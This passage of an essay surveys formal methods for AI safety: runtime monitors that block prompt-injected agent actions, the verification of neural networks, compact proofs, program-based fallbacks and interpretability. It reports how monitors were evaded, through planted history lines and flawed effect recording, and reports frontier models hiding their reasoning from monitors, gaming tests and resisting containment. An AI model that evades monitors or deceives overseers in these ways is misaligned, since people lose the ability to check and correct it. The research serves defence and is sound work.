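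Other systems check the sequence of calls as a whole. *Sapien* (2026) permits a call only if the resulting sequence could be the start of one that the policy allows. A tool by Nikolaou and colleagues checks a CaMeL program before it runs. If a security team's policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer, the tool rejects any program that could disconnect one without approval, and returns the offending path so that the model can repair the program.

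Kekatos and colleagues tested how much history helps, using recorded runs from AgentDojo. In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, it pays a supplier whose account appears in the transaction history, and in the other, it pays an attacker whose account number appears only in an email. A rule that flags every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flags only transfers to unknown accounts caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24% of the harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless runs, but on 700 from many models, switching to the second rule again removed false alarms and added none.

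An attacker can manipulate the history. When the researchers planted a single line in what the agent read, the attacker's account looked familiar in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. They fixed this by having the rule trust an account only if it appeared in the results of a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. All of these tests replayed old recordings, so they don't show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

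Some harms depend on where data goes. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that may upload a status report but must not reveal a company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying in the inventory labeled the report "sensitive". The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files. To learn what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, records what it reads, writes and tries to send, and applies the changes only if the policy permits them.

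Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A language model that reviews commands in Anthropic's Claude Code caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. The researchers had refined Tether's policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so it may raise more false alarms on unfamiliar work. Even at 4.7%, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of blocked runs would be attacks.

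The policy has 24 rules, and the researchers proved in Lean that it satisfies seven safety properties for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network. The proofs assume that Tether records each command's effects correctly. Early versions did not, and an AI attacker got past them in up to 40% of attempts until the researchers fixed the recording.

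The reply to the objection therefore works when the harm shows up in the sequence of calls or the movement of data. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a harmful line, and no label or count distinguishes this from a useful edit. Sistla and colleagues found that people or models would have to judge the content in 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another, so no formal monitor could judge these runs. A proof supplied with the program could catch some of these cases if someone had specified what the program should do.

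### Guards that depend on learned perception

The monitors for software agents work from exact records, such as the amount of a refund or the name of a file. A monitor for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, which cars get from neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking an action against a faulty picture of the world does no good.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception would have had the same problem, even if it had been proven to always brake for a pedestrian on a collision course.

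A simpler guard could brake whenever a conventional sensor system detects something close ahead. Engineers could verify it, but it would brake late and abruptly and miss many dangers. In tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, the automatic brakes on current cars gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side collisions at junctions. A guard with its own neural network could react earlier and more smoothly, but nobody knows how to verify its perception.

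One proposal is to combine neural networks with verified safeguards, in layers like those of a nuclear power station. A station has an operating system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that intervenes if the plant leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a much higher standard. In a car, one network could drive, a second could watch for danger, and a simple verified brake could be the last resort. The second network is useful even without a proof, because each danger it averts means one fewer emergency stop.

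Multiplying the two networks' failure rates would be a mistake, because a scene that confuses one may well confuse the other. Two networks that each fail once in 10,000 dangerous situations would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and no feasible amount of testing could show that they are.

The same difficulty arises when monitors for software agents have to judge content. *Sapien* lets a policy use a language model to check some conditions, and Sistla and colleagues suggest adding trusted classifiers to Tether. Properties of the rules around the classifier can still be proved, but the overall guarantee depends on the classifier being right.

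Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road needs to recognise cyclists and pedestrians. If it runs on its own track, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose, it no longer needs sophisticated AI perception, and a conventional guard may be enough.

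## Can formal methods prove anything about the networks themselves?

A self-driving car would need fewer safeguards if engineers could prove that its network recognises pedestrians. Researchers have tried to apply formal methods to networks by calculating limits on a network's output, by using knowledge of how a network works to prove how accurate it is, and by replacing the network with a readable program. Each approach works on small networks, but none comes close to proving that a frontier language model is safe, partly because the models are too large and partly because nobody can state formally what "safe" would mean for one.

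### Limits on a network's output

Neural network verification usually means proving that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer. For an image classifier, the specification might be that the network still recognises a particular stop sign if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. This is a weak requirement, since a classifier that calls every image a stop sign would meet it. But there are far too many altered images to test one by one, so a proof has to cover all of them at once.

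Suppose a tiny network has to tell from the brightness *x* of a warning lamp whether the lamp is on. It has two hidden neurons, *a* and *b*, and it reports "on" if its score is positive:

- *a* = max(0, 2*x* − 10)
- *b* = max(0, *x*)
- score = *a* − *b* + 2.5

At a brightness of 10, both neurons equal 10 and the score is 2.5, so the network reports "on". An engineer wants to prove that it reports "on" for every brightness from 9 to 11.

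The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's value and uses them to calculate the limits for the next layer. It uses the same interval arithmetic that Soares considered safe to publish. Here *a* lies between 8 and 12, and *b* lies between 9 and 11. The lowest score these limits allow is 8 − 11 + 2.5 = −0.5, so the method can't rule out a wrong answer.

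In fact the score never falls below 1.5. The method was too pessimistic because *a* is 8 only at a brightness of 9, and *b* is 11 only at a brightness of 11. A verifier can correct this by splitting the range:

- From 9 to 10, *a* is at least 8 and *b* is at most 10, so the score is at least 0.5.
- From 10 to 11, *a* is at least 10 and *b* is at most 11, so the score is at least 1.5.

Both limits are positive, which completes the proof. The verifier could also have passed formulas forward through the network instead of numbers. Throughout the range, *a* is 2*x* − 10 and *b* is *x*, so the score is *x* − 7.5, which is at least 1.5.

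Formulas work less well for a neuron whose input could be negative or positive, because its output is flat until the input reaches zero and then rises. The verifier can enclose the output between two straight lines, which loosens the limits, or treat the flat and rising parts as separate cases. With 100 such neurons, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which is more than 10³⁰.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

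Researchers test their verifiers against each other every year. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas with splitting and runs on graphics chips. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

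Verifiers have become much faster. One set of problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for that network, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as the classifier.

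Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify than simpler networks. One set of problems used two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, but the verifier α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds per property. GPT-3 is about two million times as large as these networks. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and also found that scaling to large models was a persistent problem.

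Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but training for stronger guarantees makes it less accurate. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in every pixel, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would stay correct under any such change. When the researchers trained the same type of network to withstand changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

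Users also have to trust the verifier. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of these two small transformers. The designers of this test had left out images with known counterexamples, so a false claim would be hard to catch. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a penalty, although its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. A good competition record is weaker evidence than a proof that someone else can check. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to supply such proofs. People could then use an AI-written verifier without trusting it, as they already do with AI-written mathematics.

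A correct proof may not cover the network that people run. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Computers may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that verification is generally unsound in practice for this reason, and that a full guarantee would probably take too much computation to be practical.

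Verification is most useful for small networks with a precisely defined task. For example, engineers train networks to produce Lyapunov functions, which a verifier can check. In the competition, two tools settled all 80 problems about the stability of a simulated drone, proving 68 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 12. The network had 275 parameters and included an approximation of how the drone flies, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

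Some of the problems involved small filters that sort sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a filter with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The proofs cover only the filter. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties in this group and found counterexamples to the other 662.

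### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Bound propagation treats a network as a long calculation and uses no knowledge of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use such knowledge. They also wanted to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs, which is a broader result than robustness near one input.

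Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to every network.

The longest proof consists of running the network on all 16,777,216 possible sequences. To shorten it, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. A transformer gives each part of its input a weight, called attention. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, and then copy whatever gets the most. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, nearly all the attention goes to 40 and 39, with 40 getting the larger share, and reordering the numbers would change little.

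A shorter proof uses the fact that attention works by averaging. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, the simple sequences keep the largest number and the last number and fill the other positions with a single number, as in 12, 40, 12, 39 and 7, 40, 7, 39. The proof is shorter because each simple sequence helps to cover many others.

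Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with a simplified description and assume that whatever the description leaves out has the worst possible effect. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
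| Also simplify the network's calculations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplify further, with crude limits on the errors | 2²¹ to 2²² | As low as 0.0003% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. After that, small further reductions in computation lower accuracy a lot.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding by how many numbers an explanation leaves unexplained, and found that shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained. Proofs of the same length also tended to give better guarantees for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. A compact proof can therefore test an explanation, because a vague or inaccurate explanation leads to a long proof or a poor guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites two later papers,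 from 2024 and 2025, that use it.

### Why compact proofs did not scale

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, judged in 2025 that the result was roughly negative. Even for a toy task in a toy transformer, the computation needed for a useful proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's size, and Dougherty concluded that proofs about state-of-the-art models would require far too much computation. He now considers applying formal methods to the learned part of an AI system a nonstarter.

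Cubic growth alone might be manageable. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and parts of words), compared with 64 numbers in the toy task. That would multiply the work in the second strategy by about 480 million, but a modern AI chip could still do it in minutes. However, the strategy works only for one layer, and only because the task depends on so few of the numbers. Gross and colleagues also found a harder problem in the way small unexplained errors add up. When they simplified each of four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. In a model with dozens of layers, the limit would soon be too loose to guarantee anything useful.

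AI has made proofs much easier to write since 2024, but that doesn't remove this obstacle. The length of a compact proof is mostly the computation needed to establish the guarantee, and that computation is the same whoever designed the proof. AI systems would help if they found better explanations of what a network does, because those would allow shorter proofs. By October 2026, Gross and Agrawal had co-authored work that proved properties of ordinary software.

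### Explanations weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has looked for explanations less strict than proofs. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed starting from a presumption of independence, treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Suppose the right answer leads the next best by 5 points, and 100 unexplained parts of the network each add or subtract 0.1. A proof has to allow for all 100 errors working against the right answer, which would reduce its lead by 10 points and reverse the result. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, leaving a total of typically about 1 point, and the chance that they erase the lead is about one in 3.5 million. So a proof can't establish anything here, while a heuristic explanation gives a useful estimate.

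The estimate has to change if someone shows that the errors are connected. An attacker might have trained the network so that all 100 errors line up whenever the input contains a secret phrase. Until someone discovers this, the estimate will be badly wrong for those inputs. Safety researchers worry most about such rare, coordinated failures, so a heuristic explanation would have to come with a good search for hidden connections.

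Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic guarantees as a possible way to deal with accumulating errors. These would replace certainty with an estimate that might remain informative in a deep network. People who value formal methods because a sceptic can rerun the checker would lose that benefit, because two people can agree on every step of a heuristic explanation and still disagree about whether it has overlooked something.

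### Turning networks into programs

MIPS, the method by Michaud and colleagues that solved 32 of 62 small tasks, avoids these difficulties by replacing the network. Suppose a recurrent network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. After training, its internal state might always be close to either 0.2 or 0.9. MIPS would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. It relabels the two clusters of states as 0 and 1.
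2. It records how each state changes with each input. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it alone.
3. It searches for a formula that fits this table, and finds that the new state is 1 exactly when the old state and the input differ.
4. It writes the formula as a line of Python.

An engineer can prove by induction that the program is correct for strings of any length. It is right for an empty string, and if it is right so far, it stays right after one more digit. The proof doesn't apply to the original network, whose state might drift on a very long string, so the user should run the program instead.

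MIPS learns from a trained network rather than from human-written code, so it could in principle recover an algorithm that nobody knew. But Gross and colleagues point out that it worked on recurrent networks with only two dimensions. A language model has also learned many facts and habits of usage, which probably no short program can capture.

Developers can train a network that is easier to read instead of converting an ordinary one. Leo Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, have interpretable circuits, which are small parts of the network that each carry out a particular task. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites this work but notes that methods for tracing circuits in the model itself do not yet scale to frontier language models. The paper also cites a 2026 method by Hadad and colleagues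 that finds circuits with provable guarantees, though in vision models.

A network with simple weights can still be hard to verify. The 2026 competition included three networks for recognising traffic signs in which almost every weight is either 1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties set for these networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

### Testing what interpretability finds

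Researchers have combined formal methods and interpretability most successfully on single components of language models. Interpretability researchers often identify what a component does by watching it on particular inputs, and formal methods can test whether it would do the same on similar inputs.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two attention heads in GPT-2. Earlier researchers had given both heads the same label after finding that they look for a repeated word. If a name appears twice in a sentence, for example, the head connects the second appearance to the first. Zhang and colleagues took 60 such sentences and calculated whether tiny changes to the model's internal representation of the words could redirect each head's attention. They certified that one head's main focus would stay the same in all 60 sentences, but they could certify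 this for the other head in only one sentence.

The changes in these tests were very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, even changes two to four times as large would move a word only 3 to 7% of the way to its nearest neighbour, so the certificates don't cover replacing one word with another. Beyond the first layer, the certificates also rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin. Attacks on 450 test cases found no counterexample, but a true proof wouldn't need this evidence.

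Computing time also rises steeply with model size. In the second layer of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the calculation took about 22 seconds per input and certified 47.9% of cases. In a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, it took about 45 minutes and certified 41.1%, even though the changes were half as big. Judging by the attacks, up to 90.9% of the cases in the larger model may be stable, so the method may miss more than half of the stable ones.

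Ladner and Althoff examined a more common interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a short list of "features" with labels people can read. An auditor could refuse a request when features about dangerous germs become active. In one of their examples, "culture" refers to growing a pathogen, but replacing words with synonyms made features about workplace culture dominate. The auditor would then have let the request through.

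Researchers used a neural network verifier to calculate how far an autoencoder can deviate from the model it describes. For GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. When they retrained the autoencoder for one layer with verification in mind, the guaranteed maximum error fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive a change of wording. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

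The same method can verify autoencoders for individual layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Proofs about whole networks that rely on an explanation of how the network works have so far succeeded only on toy models with a few thousand weights. Ladner and Althoff hope to close this gap by verifying one block of a model at a time and showing that all of a block's possible outputs fall within the range of inputs for which they verified the next block. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the range they could handle was about five times too small. Success would show that an explanation of GPT-2 remains accurate when someone rephrases a sentence. To show that a frontier model won't deceive its users, researchers would also need a specification of deception, which no verifier can supply.

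## Could program-based AI serve as a fallback?

Nobody can prove that a frontier language model won't deceive its users, so people might one day decide that such models are too dangerous for some or all of their work. Program-based AI could then replace these models, but only if researchers had already made it usable.

### The value of being able to switch

Paying for research on a fallback is like buying an option in finance. The buyer pays a little now for the right to do something later, and may never use it. The value of the option is

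value = *t* × *r* × *a* × *B* − *U*

where

- *t* is the chance that something triggers a switch away from neural networks
- *r* is the chance that the alternative is ready by then
- *a* is the chance that people adopt it if it is ready
- *B* is the benefit if they do
- *U* is the upkeep, meaning the cost of the research in the meantime

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a trigger is 40%, the chance that the fallback is ready is 5%, and the chance of adoption is 25%. Their product is 0.5%. If the benefit is $100 billion and the upkeep is $300 million, the option is worth $500 million − $300 million = $200 million. The table shows what happens if one of the three chances rises to 100%.

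| Change | Value of the option |
|---|---|
| None | $0.2 billion |
| The trigger is certain | $0.95 billion |
| Adoption is certain | $1.7 billion |
| Readiness is certain | $9.7 billion |

Readiness matters most because it is the smallest of the three factors and so has the most room to grow. Research can also change it most directly. If readiness is below 3%, the option costs more than it is worth.

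The benefit is the hardest number to estimate. Halving it would turn the gain into a loss of $50 million. If the fallback might prevent human extinction, someone could put the benefit at $50 trillion, and then a readiness of 0.006% would justify the upkeep. But a benefit that large would justify almost any safety research, so the estimate isn't useful for choosing between projects.

The factors also depend on each other. Faster AI progress makes a trigger more likely but leaves less time to get the fallback ready.

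### What could trigger a switch?

A slowdown in AI development now has support inside frontier AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that industry and governments may need "the option to buy time". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools this would require, which don't yet exist.

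In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let governments block dangerous models and require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled. That may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

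A slowdown would allow more time to develop a fallback, but it wouldn't by itself create demand for one. Companies would probably use the time to make their existing networks safer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that moves computing power from customers to safety research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the best timing of this policy in Gan's baseline case reduces that chance to 51%. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, but if the remaining risk were close to that high, people would have good reason to want an alternative.

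A switch could also begin with a judgement that the strongest models are too dangerous to release. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies already believe this about their unreleased models. These sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresent it. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

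Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. But companies that hold back their strongest models can keep selling older ones, which are also neural networks. Some people think companies could instead keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. Program-based methods would fit this arrangement well, because a company could release the programs and proofs a model produces without releasing the model.

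The most direct demand for program-based AI would come from a regulator that required quantitative guarantees. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed such a rule in *Provably safe systems* (2023) and compared it to drug regulation. A company has to show the authorities that a drug is safe before selling it, and the developer of a potentially harmful AI would similarly have to supply a proof that it is safe.

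There is less evidence that this trigger is coming. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) agrees that governments should be able to block models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that they would have to make contested judgement calls. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. A developer could try to meet such a ceiling with estimates based on tests, and only a rule that required proofs would exclude networks that nobody can verify.

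### Programs in place of networks

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is the clearest case for a general fallback. They expect that the powerful AI systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks. Networks would still do much of the work beforehand:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification.
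3. Under a global standard, powerful computers refuse to run any program that lacks such a proof.

People would control the specifications, with help from AI, and would not let AI write the proof checker. (Lean has since included a checker that Claude wrote, though under close human supervision.)

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that programs need not perform worse than the networks they replace. Neural networks are good at learning because training can improve them through many small adjustments, while searching through all possible programs is much harder. This advantage applies only during training. Suppose a network learns from thousands of temperature readings that a room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. A single line of code can express this rule, and a computer can run it at least as fast as the network.

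Someone still has to get the rule out of the network. The model could write down what it knows, as a scientist does, or another AI could work it out from the model's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a model might need human-level intelligence to explain itself this thoroughly, and some researchers think it would then be too late. Today's models already write excellent programs, which removes part of this worry. But a model may be able to write an operating system and still be unable to write down everything it uses to recognise a face.

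Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can protect people from a much more intelligent AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property either has a proof or can be violated in some way that a powerful AI may find. The logic is sound, but the proof could be too long for anyone to find. The AI could also exploit the specification gap.

### Scientist AI, a partly neural alternative

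Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is working on a fallback that keeps a neural network at its centre. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe "Scientist AI", which combines a neural Predictor with ordinary code that people can audit. The Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, and the code decides what to do with the estimates. The design has three stages:

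1. Software separates facts from claims in the training data. If a company's press release describes a dam as safe, the data records that the company made this claim on a certain date. Whether the dam is safe is a separate question for the Predictor.
2. The Predictor learns to give probabilities that fit the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers, which should keep it from developing goals of its own.
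3. Before the code releases an answer or takes an action, it asks the Predictor how much this would raise the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If the increase is above a set limit, the code holds back.

For example, suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system does nothing and 0.2% if it acts. Acting roughly doubles the odds, so a system that allowed an increase of at most 50% would not act.

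Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A harmful plan would get past the code only if the Predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in training favours those few. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or dangers that aren't evident from the data.

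This is weaker assurance than a certificate. A sceptic can't run a proof checker on a trained Predictor to find out whether it is dangerous, and has to accept the assumptions about training instead.

The design is also incomplete, as the July 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that prepares the data but gives no finished algorithm. Money is less of a problem. In September, LawZero (2026), the non-profit developing Scientist AI, announced up to CAD 300 million in funding from Canada and Germany, more than the budget of ARIA's programme. It will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

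Scientist AI might come closer to the performance of today's models than a pure program could, because its knowledge stays in a neural network. It would suit people who had lost confidence in how companies train their models, but it would be less useful to a regulator who accepted only systems that people can read.

### Obstacles to switching

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about performance assumes that someone has found a program that is both good and verifiable. Anyone can turn a network into a program by writing out its weights and arithmetic, but the result is as hard to verify as the network. MIPS found readable programs for about half of its 62 tiny tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that learned systems beat anything people know how to code at translation, image generation and conversation.

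Some researchers doubt that a general version is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who suspected that the only provably safe general AI would be a fictitious one that needs "infeasibly much computational resources". He based this on intuition rather than calculation, but nobody has refuted it by building such a system.

The fallback would also have to compete with whichever neural networks people still trusted. If the strongest models became unacceptable, a model from two years earlier might still be safe enough for most office work, and much better at it than any verified program.

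A second obstacle is time. The table gives estimates by Lifland and by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, of how long various measures would delay advanced AI. The estimates are uncertain, and those for the two waiting periods assume that companies apply them consistently.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
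| A 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| A 15% cap on computing power for making AI more capable | Runaway acceleration of AI progress | About a year |

Even a year is short compared with earlier projects. The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, and Dalrymple's original plan supposed that even after ARIA's programme had succeeded, a gatekeeper would still seem 13 years away. AI agents have since made verification much faster, as the four-week proof about Signal shows. But that project started with finished code and a well-understood definition of secure messaging. A team replacing a general assistant in a year would start without finished code or an equally clear definition of what to prove.

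Rivals might also refuse to switch. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors. Replacing its best models with less capable programs would set a company back much further than a 14-day wait.

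*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others don't follow. A company could switch to program-based AI on the same terms, but it would return to neural networks if its rivals kept using them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to solve this with hardware that physically can't run unproven programs. This would work only if nobody could get enough hardware without this restriction, which would require the kind of international agreement that ARIA no longer expects in time.

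### When neural networks write the fallback

Anyone building a fallback today would use neural networks to write its programs and proofs, because they are far better at it than older search methods. This may defeat the purpose of a fallback, depending on which networks people can still use when they need it.

- If companies can't release their strongest models but can run them in a closed data centre, the models can write programs there, and only programs that pass a proof checker need to leave.
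- If the strongest models are too dangerous to run at all, older models can write the programs, though they will fail at harder tasks.
- If people reject all large neural networks, they will need another kind of generator. This is what MIRI looked for and failed to find.

The employees' fears fall between the first two cases. Their companies run the models internally, but the models have been hard to contain in tests. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

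In the first two cases, program-based AI mostly stops being a separate way to produce intelligence. It becomes a rule that people deploy only programs they can check, along with the languages and checkers needed to enforce that rule. This makes the fallback cheaper to maintain, because companies already have reason to develop the same tools for ordinary software, but also less independent of the networks. If people lost access to the networks, existing programs would keep running, but repairing them or writing new ones would be much harder.

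An untrusted model can build any component that people can completely specify. Components that act on the physical world are hard to specify this way. Engineers could, for instance, translate the design rules for bridges into Lean and require a proof that every new design follows them. But the rules work today because the people who follow them want their bridges to stand. A misaligned model could search for a design that follows every rule and still collapses in an unusual wind.

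For a general AI, the specification would have to rule out every kind of serious harm. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with easier problems such as computer security. An untrusted model might therefore build many parts of a general fallback, but nobody yet knows how to write a specification for the whole system.

### General and narrow fallbacks

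A narrow fallback, which would take over a single job, is much easier to specify than a general one, which would take over most of what a frontier model does. Ammann describes a system that combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers all three together. On a power grid, the main controller could be a neural network that saves fuel by keeping few power stations in reserve, and the backup could be a simple program that keeps more of them running. The backup would waste fuel, but this would matter little if it took over for only a few hours a year.

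The other obstacles are also smaller. A grid operator can build and rehearse the backup in advance, and can switch to it without asking competitors or foreign governments to do the same. A local fault can prompt the switch, and local faults are far more common than a worldwide loss of confidence in neural networks. The benefit is smaller too, though Ammann estimates that trustworthy AI in areas such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

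In clinical trials, a narrow fallback would probably help people plan instead of controlling anything. A program could propose a trial design with a proof that the design has at most a 5% chance of making a useless drug look effective, given stated assumptions about the patients. Researchers could keep using the program if they stopped trusting a language model's advice, though the proof would not show that the drug was safe.

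The evidence for narrow fallbacks is strongest in software and simple control systems. The rebuilt HACMS helicopter kept attackers away from its flight controls, and engineers can verify a conventional guidance system that takes over from the AI flying a drone. Fallbacks for power grids and clinical trials are mostly still plans. ARIA cancelled its second phase of energy projects, and Ammann treats both areas as later goals, after cybersecurity. There is no working example of a general fallback, even on a small scale.

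Narrow fallbacks could keep electricity and water running if a country had to switch off its most capable models. They could not replace those models in research, programming or everyday advice, so the country would still be under pressure to switch them back on.

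## What has interpretability delivered for the same networks?

People who keep using neural networks, or switch them back on after a scare, will want to know what the networks are trying to do. Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to find out. They have found cases where models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested, and they have identified some of the motives that other researchers had planted in models. But nobody has a complete explanation of a frontier model, and failing to find a motive is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

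### Reading a network's activations

Suppose a minister asks two models whether to close a power station, and both write the same report in favour of closing it. One has concluded that the plant is unsafe, while the other has learned that ministers reward advice they already agree with. Neither a proof checker nor a runtime monitor can distinguish these models. The difference would matter if the minister later wanted to keep a dangerous plant open, because the second model could recommend doing so.

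The two models must have reached their recommendations differently, so a researcher might be able to tell them apart by their activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Anyone with access to a model can easily record its activations, but working out what they mean is hard. Researchers have four main methods for doing so.

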